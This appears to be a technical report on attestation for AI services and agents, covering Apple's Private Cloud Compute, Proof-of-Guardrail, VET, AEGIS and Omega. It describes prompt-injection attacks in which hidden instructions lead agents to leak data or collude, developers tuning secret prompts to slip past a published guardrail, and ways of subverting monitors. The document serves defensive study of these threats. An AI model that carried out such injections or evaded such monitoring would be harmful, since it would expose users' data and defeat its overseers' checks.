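| Answering requests on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, well configured | about 3% |
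| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Answering requests with standard, unadjusted software | 30–40% |

The GPU's calculations take about as long with protection as without it. Most of the extra time comes from communication, because the processor has to send the GPU an encrypted command for every small piece of work. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test, each step of text generation required about 181 commands, and protection slowed a step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds when the processor sent them one at a time. When the software recorded the commands in advance and submitted them together, a step took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, about 4% longer.

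*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured larger losses on an earlier generation of hardware, with throughput falling 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. The tests used different software as well as different chips, so the gap doesn't show how much better the newer GPU is. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that configuration could explain a good deal of the gap.

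Their figures leave out the time needed to start a confidential virtual machine and check its attestation, and they didn't test whether the protection withstands attack. The table also doesn't show that NVIDIA's detailed performance-tracing tools are disabled in confidential mode because they could reveal protected data, which makes a slow service harder to diagnose.

### Google's and Meta's equivalents

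Google and Meta have built similar services, and a useful way to compare them with PCC is by what an outsider can check.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's Private AI Compute has a public record of its server software, a technical brief and an independent audit. People would still need the software itself to work out what a listed release does. Google also plans to store a memory on its servers that follows users between devices. It could then no longer rely on deleting everything after each answer, so the important question would be who can decrypt the stored memory.

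Google is extending hardware protection to its own AI chips as well. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes a new system in which AMD processors check the identity and security settings of Google's chips before giving them access to protected memory. Google had not yet published key security details.

Meta announced Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Its published design uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs, and the phone compares the server's measurement with a ledger that another company keeps. This improves on a log that the service's operator runs, because Meta would need the other company's cooperation to show one user a false entry.

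Apple has its own four-level scale for such comparisons. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, presented it at a conference in June, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 relies on company policy, and level 1 adds sealed environments that auditors can examine. Level 2 adds public transparency and non-targetability, and level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple designed the scale around features that PCC has, so PCC's high position on it isn't independent evidence. The levels do show why "runs in a trusted execution environment" is an incomplete description of a service.

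### Source code, binaries and settings

Apple publishes source code for only some of PCC's security-critical components, and nobody outside Apple can confirm that this code produced the programs on the servers. That would require reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file, and Dittmar and colleagues criticize PCC for lacking them. The published programs also lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that make compiled code easier to follow.

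In experiments, PCC's live servers did not always behave as the published source and Apple's documentation describe. The source checks the signature on the token that proves a device may use PCC, but the servers still accepted the token after researchers replaced that signature with zeros. The documentation describes a check that each one-time token comes from the same device's main token, but requests succeeded with tokens from another Mac. Some "one-time" tokens worked between two and five times.

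None of this let them read anyone else's requests or use PCC without a valid one-time token. But anyone who had read only the source and documentation would have been wrong about what the servers did. Dittmar and colleagues think the signature check exists but is switched off.

Attestation in Private Cloud Compute refers to the compiled programs, which Apple publishes, so researchers can examine them directly without having to trust the source. This is a good answer to the worry that Apple might run something secret, but analysing a large compiled program takes much more work than reading its source. Reproducible builds would let many more people contribute to the review.

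A security flaw reported in 2026 could have let an attacker in a privileged position on the network change a server's settings as it started and redirect some of its logging data, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026). That data included timings and token counts, but not the full text of prompts. Apple paid the researcher who found the flaw $150,000, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*. Apple has fixed it, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against real users.

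In this case, the approved programs were unchanged, but altered settings made them behave differently, and the security checks could miss that alteration. An agent's configuration file needs measuring for the same reason, since it may control which commands the agent can run without asking.

### Physical access and the chip makers

On its own servers, Apple designs the processor, writes the operating system, approves the software and runs the log, so someone who distrusts Apple entirely gains little from a certificate it issued. Apple involves some outsiders, including the relay operator and an independent observer who monitors the checks on new servers when they arrive. It also commissioned an outside audit of its controls for preparing PCC servers for use. The audit covers May 2025 to April 2026 (Apple, 2026), a period that ended before the announcement about Google Cloud.

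The extension reduces dependence on Apple's hardware but adds dependence on Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Each supplies chips and firmware that could contain mistakes and has signing keys that could leak.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestation reports. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from the threats TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to stop, and rely on the data centre's own security to prevent them. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider's buildings and staff, but much less satisfactory for one who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, because the provider's staff can reach the machines.

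Apple, by contrast, includes a skilled attacker with physical access in its threat model. It accepts that such an attacker might extract data from a server, and tries to make this expensive, easy to detect and useless for targeting a particular user. Before sealing one of its own servers, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components. It then activates a tamper-detection switch, and inspects the server again at the data centre.

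In Google's data centres, there are two roots of trust, so a forged report from one vendor's chip should not be enough where the phone also requires evidence from another vendor's. The ledger should stop an attacker from buying a similar server, opening it and passing it off as part of PCC. It offers less protection against an insider who opens a server already on the list, and who may also be able to attack both roots of trust because they are in the same machine.

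Adding vendors can therefore make forgery harder but leaks more likely. An attacker has to defeat both roots of trust to forge the combined evidence, but a flaw in any one component that handles the data unencrypted may be enough to steal it, even while both reports remain genuine. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) makes a similar point about the additional firmware and supply chains that users now have to trust.

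### What the user learns

After these checks, the user knows that a genuine PCC server running a publicly listed release received the request, but not whether the release handles data as Apple describes. Husain and Nguyen built a small experiment around this difference. Their example is Apple Reference Image, a service from 2026 that helps prove a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw photograph to PCC, which checks it and produces the finished picture.

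One experiment used two simplified server programs that each accept a photograph and return a processed copy. The first saves nothing, while the second also runs a training step on a small neural network and saves part of the gradient, the numbers that indicate how to adjust the network. Both programs' measurements were recorded in a simulated transparency log, and each program was sent 27 photographs. Both passed every check and returned identical pictures.

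The saved numbers look like ordinary training data, but they contain the image. For one neuron in the network's first layer, the arithmetic is:

```
weight gradient  =  g × x
bias gradient    =  g
x                =  weight gradient / bias gradient
```

Here x is the list of pixel values and g is a single nonzero number. Dividing one saved quantity by the other almost exactly recovers the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph that the network received. The saved data is about 48 kilobytes.

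The experiment didn't use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs. The second program passed because they had put it on the approved list. In the real system, Apple would have to publish such a program, and a researcher might find the hidden step. Attestation makes that discovery possible, but someone still has to inspect the program. Husain and Nguyen recommend denying the program permanent storage and outgoing connections unless it needs them, because these restrictions would be easier to check than every calculation it performs.

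An agent's mistakes can also be hard to explain afterward. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a dental appointment, and the assistant misreads an email and cancels it. This can happen even when the approved software runs on a genuine server and no one else sees the email. The phone can show which PCC release handled the request, and a researcher could run that release on a Mac, but Apple's research tools use demonstration models that might not make the same mistake. PCC has also deleted the request and everything the model read while handling it, so the server has no record that could explain the cancellation.

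## Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting that a safety check ran

An iPhone can check Apple's servers because Apple publishes the software that runs on them. Most developers of online AI agents keep their code and instructions secret, so users have nothing to compare a measurement with. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to let users confirm something narrower, that a guardrail the developer advertises ran. A guardrail is a check that can block or change what the agent writes and does.

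Sahara AI's project page of the same title uses an investment assistant from a fictional company, ALICE, to illustrate the problem. The company advertises fact-checked, unbiased answers but has switched off the fact-checker and told the model to promote ALICE stock, exaggerating if necessary. A user who asks about the stock gets an enthusiastic recommendation and can't tell that the check is missing. A careless developer could cause the same problem by misconfiguring the guardrail.

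### A public wrapper around a private agent

The design publishes the guardrail and keeps the agent secret:

1. The developer puts the guardrail, its settings and the code that enforces it into a wrapper program, and publishes the wrapper's source.
2. A trusted execution environment loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The developer loads the private agent, including its standing instructions to the model. The measurement is already complete, so it reveals nothing about the agent.
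4. A user sends a request, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its messages and tool calls, and produces a response, r.
5. The wrapper obtains a signed report that contains its measurement, m, and a commitment, d, to this particular exchange.

```
m = Hash(wrapper program)
d = Hash(x, r)
```

The user can hash the request and the response and compare the result with the signed value, d. Without d, the report would show only that a guarded agent was running somewhere, so the developer could display the report beside text from an unguarded agent.

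| The user's check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the hardware platform's root certificate | A report that the developer invented or edited |
| m matches the measurement of the public wrapper | A missing or altered guardrail |
| d matches the hash of the request and response | An answer that someone changed after the check, or a report from a different exchange |

The platform signs whatever value the wrapper supplies as d, without checking what it represents. The wrapper's public code shows how it calculates d, so a user can interpret d only if m matches that code.

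The developer can still cheat when all three values match. They usually relay messages between the user and the agent, so could submit the same question 20 times and forward the most convenient answer. That answer would have passed the guardrail and would have a valid report.

Jin and colleagues consider *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) the most relevant earlier work. Its method proves that the model a user is talking to has passed a safety audit. A guardrail proof covers a single response, and the developer can change the agent without repeating an audit. A zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates a fact about a program without revealing the program, is another possibility. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that it could show that some code is safe without showing that the agent in the conversation is running that code.

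### What an AWS report contains

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud feature that splits off a small, isolated virtual machine from one the customer already rents. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no permanent storage, no way to log in and no network connection of its own. It communicates only with the customer's main virtual machine, so its internet traffic has to pass through that machine, which the developer controls.

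The root of trust is the Nitro Hypervisor, the software that divides an AWS server among virtual machines. It measures the enclave and issues the signed reports. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists the fields in a report, which include a timestamp, an optional nonce and up to 1,024 bytes of data from the program running in the enclave. The wrapper puts d in that last field.

The report also contains several measurements. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 covers the whole enclave image, PCR1 covers the Linux kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 covers the application. In debug mode these measurements are all zeros, so a developer can't pass off a debugging session as a normal enclave.

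The project page's instructions compare only PCR2. This is a serious gap because a developer could put the unmodified wrapper and guardrail files in an image with a modified kernel that interferes with the guardrail, and PCR2 would still match. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) recommends checking all three PCR values, which would take the user almost no extra effort because the attestation report already contains them.

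The user also needs a reliable source for the expected values. Copying them from the developer is risky unless somebody has inspected the image they came from, and rebuilding the image from source can give different hashes. When Trail of Bits compared copies of AWS's start-up program and enclave driver from three sources, no two hashes matched. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* describes one solution, a notary service that records a measurement only after enough authorized people approve it.

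The same AWS article describes how Fireblocks, a digital asset company, puts the hash of a message in a signed report so that one enclave can trust a message from another. Binding a report to a particular output is therefore already used in practice, though here for programs that sign transactions together, not for AI agents.

### Tests with OpenClaw

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and reply to messages on its owner's behalf. The enclave starts a local proxy server, which is OpenClaw's only route to a language model, in this case GPT-5.1. The proxy intercepts the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs and applies the guardrail. To simplify checking, it holds back each response until the response is complete.

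The Proof-of-Guardrail experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Loki extracts factual claims from a response and checks them with web searches.

Proof-of-Guardrail tests its proofs by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials show that the prototype handles hashes and signatures correctly, but they didn't include a modified kernel or a hostile program inside the enclave.

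Running in the enclave added 25–38% to the time for each step:

| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing a response (safety test) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing a response (factual test) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Encryption and network proxies account for the extra time. Producing a report took another 98 ms, and checking one took 5 ms. The percentages are rough because the times varied widely between requests. The delay seems tolerable for a chatbot, and a user already waiting 16 seconds for a fact check may not care much about four more.

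The enclave ran on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. A small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. AWS doesn't charge extra for enclaves, but it doesn't offer them on the smaller type of machine, and its Intel and AMD machines need at least four virtual processors to support them. For a developer who already rents a suitable machine, the added cost would be much lower, or zero if the machine has enough spare memory and processing power.

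### The demonstration on Telegram

The team also put the agent on the messaging service Telegram. In a published conversation, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to invest it all in a newly launched crypto token and asks for an attested answer. The agent advises against it and summarizes the attestation. The user can then type a command to get the full report.

This version hashes only the response, not the question. Suppose the agent answers "Yes, that is safe" to someone asking about a savings account. The developer could show the same answer and report to someone asking about the crypto token, and every check would succeed. The full d would prevent this because it includes x, but the demonstration doesn't use the full d.

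Users also have to compare the attested text with the text in the chat. In the published conversation, the agent claims that the report contains its exact response, but the two differ after the opening "No". The difference may only come from editing the example for publication, but it could also happen in practice, because the model writes the report's text in a tool call and may word its chat message differently. The project page's instructions check the hash of the text supplied with the report, so following them would not detect the difference.

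### A guardrail that runs and fails

Even a perfect proof would establish only that the guardrail ran. In the team's own tests, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe content. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail catches:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54)
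   = 0.56
```

At these rates, for every 100 unsafe messages, the guardrail would catch 54, miss 46 and raise about 38 false alarms. Each of the 46 missed messages would come with a valid proof. Loki did better at detecting false answers, catching 81% of them, but it also rejected 39% of the factual ones.

A guardrail may also check for the wrong thing. If ALICE instructed its agent to mention only true, favourable facts about the company, Loki could correctly approve every claim in an answer that still misled the user.

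Users need the guardrail's published code to know what m represents, but a dishonest developer can study the same code and test prompts against a private copy until one gets harmful answers through. The developer can then put that prompt in the agent, which remains secret. This attack is more worrying than an ordinary jailbreak by a user because the attacker controls the agent's instructions and can practise unnoticed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the risk and state that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

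### How far the remedies go

*Proof-of-Guardrail* mainly recommends that users require proof of a "best-practice" open-source guardrail, with researchers and the wider community deciding which ones qualify. This would stop a developer from choosing an especially weak one, and could also make a large difference to accuracy. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on requests from ToxicChat, the dataset used in *Proof-of-Guardrail*'s safety tests. Llama Guard 3 scored 54 out of 100, close to the earlier result, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B scored 83.

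Newer models still make mistakes. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B missed about 22% of the harmful requests across six test sets. A stricter setting missed only about 5%, but its ToxicChat score dropped to 69, so users would get more false alarms. Liu and colleagues' own guardrail scored an encouraging 94 on a collection of adversarial examples. However, those examples were fixed in advance, and a developer with a private copy of the guardrail can keep inventing new ones.

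Flaws in the wrapper need a different remedy. The private agent is not part of m, so if it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it might disable the guardrail without changing the measurement. The prototype also runs a small server inside the enclave that accepts text and returns a signed report. Unless the wrapper restricts access to that server, a malicious program could submit text that never went through the guardrail, without having to disable it.

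Jin and colleagues therefore suggest that developers be allowed to load only prompts and other material that can't run as code, and that the wrapper must be free of vulnerabilities. This works well for a financial chatbot with a few fixed tools, but it is much less convincing for an agent with a command line, because the model can turn an innocent-looking prompt into commands. In the dependency update, the agent has to download a library and run its install script, which is the sort of unknown code that the wrapper must keep out. The tools could run on a separate machine, but the proof would not cover what happened there.

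*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts more of the decision into fixed rules. For each user request, the system lists the tools and system calls the agent should need, and a monitor blocks anything else. The attestation covers the list and the monitor's decisions, and adds less than 1% overhead. An injected instruction to email a password would fail if the list didn't include sending email, however harmless the message looked to a classifier. The list offers less protection if the task already requires email. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with privacy laws, so some of its checks can still be unreliable.

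### Services outside the enclave

The prototype's enclave contains the guardrail's code but not Llama Guard 3, the model that makes the safety classification. The code reaches the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI providers. The proof therefore shows that the code requested a classification and used the reply, but not which model produced the reply. The proof would still be valid if the outside service returned "safe" every time.

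The wrapper can check OpenRouter's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real service and that nobody has altered the traffic on the way, but this doesn't protect against the service itself. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that such routers decrypt everything they carry, so a malicious router could read credentials or replace a library in an install command with a malicious one of a similar name. Their solution puts the part of the router that handles messages inside an enclave too, which adds about 6 ms per request. They assume that the model provider is honest.

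Running the guardrail model on a confidential GPU, like those in Apple's extended system, would remove this dependence. KNOX runs its models that way. Loki would still depend on the accuracy of the web pages it finds, and any other outside tool would need its own evidence.

As Trail of Bits emphasizes, users must also trust AWS completely, because AWS owns both the signing keys and the machines. Jin and colleagues accept this because the developer already relies on AWS to run the agent. But the user may never have chosen AWS, and there is no independent second signature like the one Apple requires in Google's data centres.

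AWS doesn't endorse the guardrail or the answer by signing a report. It provides enclaves and signed reports as regular services, while Jin's *ClawGuard* describes the guardrail system as a research prototype.

In December 2026 AWS also announced Greenlight, which turns a company's written instructions into rules for its agents. It enforces them outside the agent's environment so that the agent can't bypass them, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) describes it as a preview. Greenlight could help an honest company control an agent that handles refunds, but ALICE's customers would still need evidence of which rules the company had applied, because the company chooses them.

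## VET and AEGIS: evidence of what an agent did

A proof that one guardrail ran covers only one check on one answer. An agent that manages money or analyses data takes many steps, and any of them can go wrong. The VET system protects against a dishonest operator by producing evidence that each step came from the agent the operator advertised. AEGIS compares an agent's actions with the limits of its assigned job, to protect against outsiders who hijack the agent with malicious input.

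### Execution traces

The company or person running an agent, whom VET calls the host, can swap the model for a cheaper one, alter its input, or write the answer by hand. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), each agent has an Agent Identity Document that lists its model, its tools and the method for checking each one's results. The hash of this document is the agent's identity, so replacing the model or a tool makes it a different agent to a verifier.

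While the agent works, the host collects a proof for every call to the model or a tool. A short trace from a trading agent might look like this:

```
step 1   price feed   input: "ETH"               result: 3,000        proof A
step 2   model        input: "ETH is at 3,000"   output: "sell 10%"   proof B
```

The verifier checks both proofs and checks that the price in step 2 matches the price from step 1. A host who wanted the agent to sell could tell the model that the price was 2,000 and get a valid proof of the model's reply. The trace would still fail, because the two prices wouldn't match.

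The proofs can be of different kinds. Grigor and colleagues give rough estimates of what each costs:

| Proof | Best use | Whom the verifier trusts | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE that runs the component | Models and tools on the host's own machines | Hardware maker | 1–1.3 times |
| TEE that relays messages to an online service | Public data, such as prices | Hardware maker and the service | About the same |
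| Notarized web session | Online services that receive secrets | Notary and the service | 2–5 times |
| Several parties repeat the work | Small programs that always give the same result | Most of those parties | One run per party |
| Cryptographic proof of the calculation | Very small programs | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 100–10,000 times |

A trace is provably reliable if every proof in it is reliable, but only against attackers that all of those proofs can withstand. A strong proof for the model therefore doesn't make up for a weak proof for the price feed.

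### Notarized web sessions

Most agents call a model on a vendor's servers, and the vendor supplies no proof that an answer came from it. The encrypted connection doesn't prove this either. Both ends hold the same session keys, so the agent's host could invent a reply and encrypt it exactly as the vendor's server would.

A notarized session prevents this by bringing in another party, the notary:

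1. The host and the notary open the connection together. Each has only part of the secret material, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. The host sends the request and reads the reply. The notary can't read either.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the session, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The host shows the verifier selected parts, such as the model's answer, and keeps others hidden, such as the password for the vendor's service.

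This method requires no changes by the vendor, so it is much easier to adopt than one that needs special hardware in the vendor's data centre. However, the session proves only that the reply came from the vendor's server, so anyone relying on VET must trust the vendor to run the model it names.

It also depends on the notary being honest. A host who secretly controlled the notary could get a signature on an invented conversation. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among independent organizations or running the notary in a TEE. In their tests, a TEE increased the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds.

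### The trading agent and the cost of its proofs

VeriTrade, the demonstration agent, gets prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. It uses a TEE relay for the market data, which is public, and notarized sessions for the model, because requests to the model contain a password and may contain private instructions. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay handled the model's messages too, but the difference hardly matters to an agent that trades periodically.

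Longer conversations are more of a problem. The host resends the whole conversation with each message, so the notarized session has to carry more data every time. Grigor and colleagues measured the time per message with five models:

| Model | No proof | TEE relay | Notarized, 1st message | Notarized, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
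| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

VET describes the overhead as typically below three times the normal time, but by the 32nd message it is above that for four of the five models. The paper's own notaries also accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, which a coding agent could exceed by reading a few long source files. Summarizing older parts of the conversation would help with both problems.

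VeriTrade shows that the proofs work but does not show that the agent trades well. VET also has no protection against replay, so a host could present Monday's genuine "sell" decision on Thursday. The host can also pick the most convenient of several genuine answers, as a developer using Proof-of-Guardrail can. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that VET authenticates an agent's outputs but does not yet make the agent independent of its host.

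### AEGIS and the limits of a job

On a supercomputer, researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, commonly Slurm, and many jobs share the same storage. An agent in one of these jobs usually runs under the researcher's account, so it can open files from all the researcher's projects. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) worry that an agent could follow instructions hidden in a data file, read another project's data, and send it out inside ordinary requests to its language model. The supercomputer's network monitors would show only encrypted traffic to an approved address.

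AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour. For a job that averages readings from weather stations, the profile might be:

```
read      /climate/stations
write     /climate/results
run       Python
connect   language model's address only, at most 5 MB sent
share     no files with other agents
```

The researcher can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job ID, so a hijacked agent can't substitute a more permissive one. Using a language model saves work, but it could misunderstand the task and allow too much. Li and colleagues recommend human review where security matters most.

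On each machine, AEGIS uses eBPF to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. These record when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to an address, sends data or starts a program. Every second, a collector signs these records and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

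Some attacks can be detected only by looking at several agents together. Suppose one agent is allowed to read confidential data and another is allowed to contact the outside world. If an attacker hijacks both, the first can copy the data to a shared folder and the second can send it out, possibly without either exceeding its own limits. The verifier therefore records file access across the whole cluster and raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. Legitimate agents also pass files to each other, so profiles can permit sharing.

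AEGIS uses the word "attestation" more loosely than the systems in earlier sections. It relies on signed software records as evidence and assumes that the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy, so someone who controlled the kernel could falsify the records. Measured boot could provide some evidence that the machine started with the approved kernel.

### What the AEGIS tests found

Li and colleagues ran four attacks, three times each, on a real machine. AEGIS detected all of them, typically after half a second:

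| How the attacker reached the agent | Data sent before detection | What AEGIS noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file in shared storage | 68 bytes | Forbidden file, unapproved address |
| Text in a temporary folder shared by several jobs | 50 bytes | Unapproved address |
| Compromised tool | 519 bytes | Sensitive file, outgoing data |
| Two hijacked agents working together | 503 bytes | Forbidden file, transfer between agents |

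The typical delay is half a second because the attacks began midway through the one-second reporting period. The amounts of data sent were small mostly because the test attacks tried to send little. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, an attacker could send about 60 megabytes in half a second, and a password fits in 50 bytes. Reporting ten times a second cuts the delay to 50 milliseconds but raises the verifier's processor use from 0.04% to about 0.44%. The monitoring on each machine adds more overhead. It slowed a test that only read files by 28%, though ordinary jobs spend much less of their time reading files.

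Six legitimate workflows containing 42 actions produced no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If each action had an independent 7% chance of causing a false alarm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 42. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, so even a 1% rate would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

In a simulated version of the tests, removing any one of four specialized checks from AEGIS let one of the four attacks through. One of those checks, which searches for known malicious instructions, is off by default. An AEGIS profile that only restricted file locations caught none of the attacks. Ordinary file auditing, network monitoring and strict sandboxing each caught two.

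The same team designed the attacks and the checks, so the four-out-of-four result is weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle attacks that nobody has thought of yet. AEGIS can't read the encrypted requests to the language model. If an agent is allowed to read a confidential file and send 5 megabytes to the model's address, AEGIS has no obvious way to tell a normal request from one that leaks part of the file. The cap on outgoing data limits such leaks but doesn't prevent them.

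### A correct log of a wrong answer

A job can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the weather agent has to average readings from three stations. Two report 20 and 22 degrees Celsius. The third reports 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 degrees Celsius), but the column heading says only "temp".

| Logged action | Limit in the profile | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `/climate/stations/today.csv` | May read this folder | Compliant |
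| Sends 12 KB to the language model | At most 5 MB | Compliant |
| Runs `average.py` with Python | May run Python | Compliant |
| Writes `/climate/results/mean.txt` | May write to this folder | Compliant |

The script calculates:

```
agent's answer    (20 + 22 + 68) / 3  =  36.7
correct answer    (20 + 22 + 20) / 3  =  20.7
```

Every entry in the log is authentic. If the agent also used VET, the proofs would show that the advertised model wrote the script from the genuine data. If `mean.txt` already held last month's correct result, the agent has overwritten it. The profile allows this too, and neither system keeps the old version.

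A check on the result would help, such as a rule that rejects averages above 30 degrees for this region. A tighter profile wouldn't, because the agent needs all these permissions to do the job. The evidence is still useful after someone notices the error. AEGIS's log shows which file the agent read and when, and VET's trace contains the script, so the researcher can find the faulty line.

### Omega: many agents in one attested machine

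*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines hardware attestation with limits on what agents can do. Omega is designed to run many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine, with the language model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. An orchestrator that the agents can't modify checks each tool call and each message between agents against a policy. A policy can list the permitted tools, cap how many times an agent uses one, or require the user's approval.

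With each result, the user gets a signed report that covers the request, policy, model, agent and answer, together with the relevant part of the action log. Measuring and checking everything from scratch took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, so Omega reuses those measurements and makes new ones only for what has changed. A later request adds about 0.2 seconds for its input and output.

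In the tests, malicious text in the agent's input caused a harmful tool call in 90–100% of attempts without policies and in none with them. Preventing one type of attack depended on the user refusing a suspicious request. The researchers wrote each policy with a known attack in mind, so the tests show that the enforcement works but not that people will write adequate policies.

The policy stopped every attack, but the agent still often failed to complete the task. With the best of three models, the agent made the correct tool call 99% of the time on clean input, 71% with the malicious text, and 81% with the malicious text and the policy.

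The prototype also lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to separate the agents from the orchestrator, and Bodea and colleagues ran the tests without trusted boot. They estimate that the privilege levels would add almost no time. The system's isolation will remain untested until someone builds the complete system and attacks it.

### Chains of agents

Omega is simplest when all the agents are in one machine, but an agent may delegate part of its work to an agent that another company runs. In the dependency update, the developer's agent could ask an outside security agent to check the new library, and that agent could call a vulnerability scanner. The developer's agent then receives the answer "Version 4.2 has no known vulnerabilities."

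To rely on this, the developer needs evidence about the software that both the security agent and the scanner run. The evidence must also be fresh, because the scan might have run last week, before someone reported a flaw. A nonce from the developer's agent shows only that the security agent's report is fresh. The scan inside it could be older. The security agent would have to pass the nonce on to the scanner, or send the scanner a new one and include its signed reply.

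The developer also needs to know where the answer came from (its provenance). The reassuring sentence might be the scanner's output, or the security agent might have read it in the library's own documentation. In either case, the developer would receive the same signed message from the same genuine agent.

Current attestation mostly connects one verifier with one protected environment. If the developer's agent has checked the security agent, and the security agent has checked the scanner, the developer still can't automatically trust the scanner. According to Forough and colleagues, that trust depends on what the security agent checked and whether it had authority to check on the developer's behalf. A similar arrangement works more easily in Apple's PCC Agent because Apple approves the software at every link in the chain.

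Their survey rates four systems on how well they protect communication between agents:

| System | Approach | Proves the sender | Provenance | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Runs agents in an attested virtual machine | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AttestMCP | Adds attestation to a common protocol for connecting agents to tools | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| CAEC | Lets isolated environments on Arm processors share memory | Partly | Partly | Partly |
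| BlockA2A | Records agents' actions on a blockchain | Partly | Yes | Partly |

None of them fully solves freshness. Forough and colleagues conclude that no established framework yet combines the available protections end to end, but they consider several individual components mature enough for targeted use, such as protecting a single model or tool.

### Who authorized each step

Even a chain of genuine, up-to-date agents can do something the user never asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this happens. The main agent summarizes the task for another agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies its software but not the user. The tool receives a valid request that no longer includes the user's original instructions. One remedy is to narrow permissions at every step, so that an agent assigned to summarize a document can't also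 edit it.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a prototype on a simulated healthcare reimbursement involving four parties. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. The remaining test showed that it had no rule to narrow authority when an agent delegated work. In a separate experiment, an authorized intermediary changed the permissions and produced valid evidence for the new version. This was possible because the evidence relied on a shared secret key, which lets anyone who can check the evidence also create it.

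Separate signatures avoid that weakness. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the software around each agent signs a hash of its output. When one company delegates work to another, both sign a record of the delegation. If only the receiving company signed, a thief with its key could falsely claim that any other company had requested a job. Because both must sign, the thief would need both keys, but the delegating company has to be online to sign.

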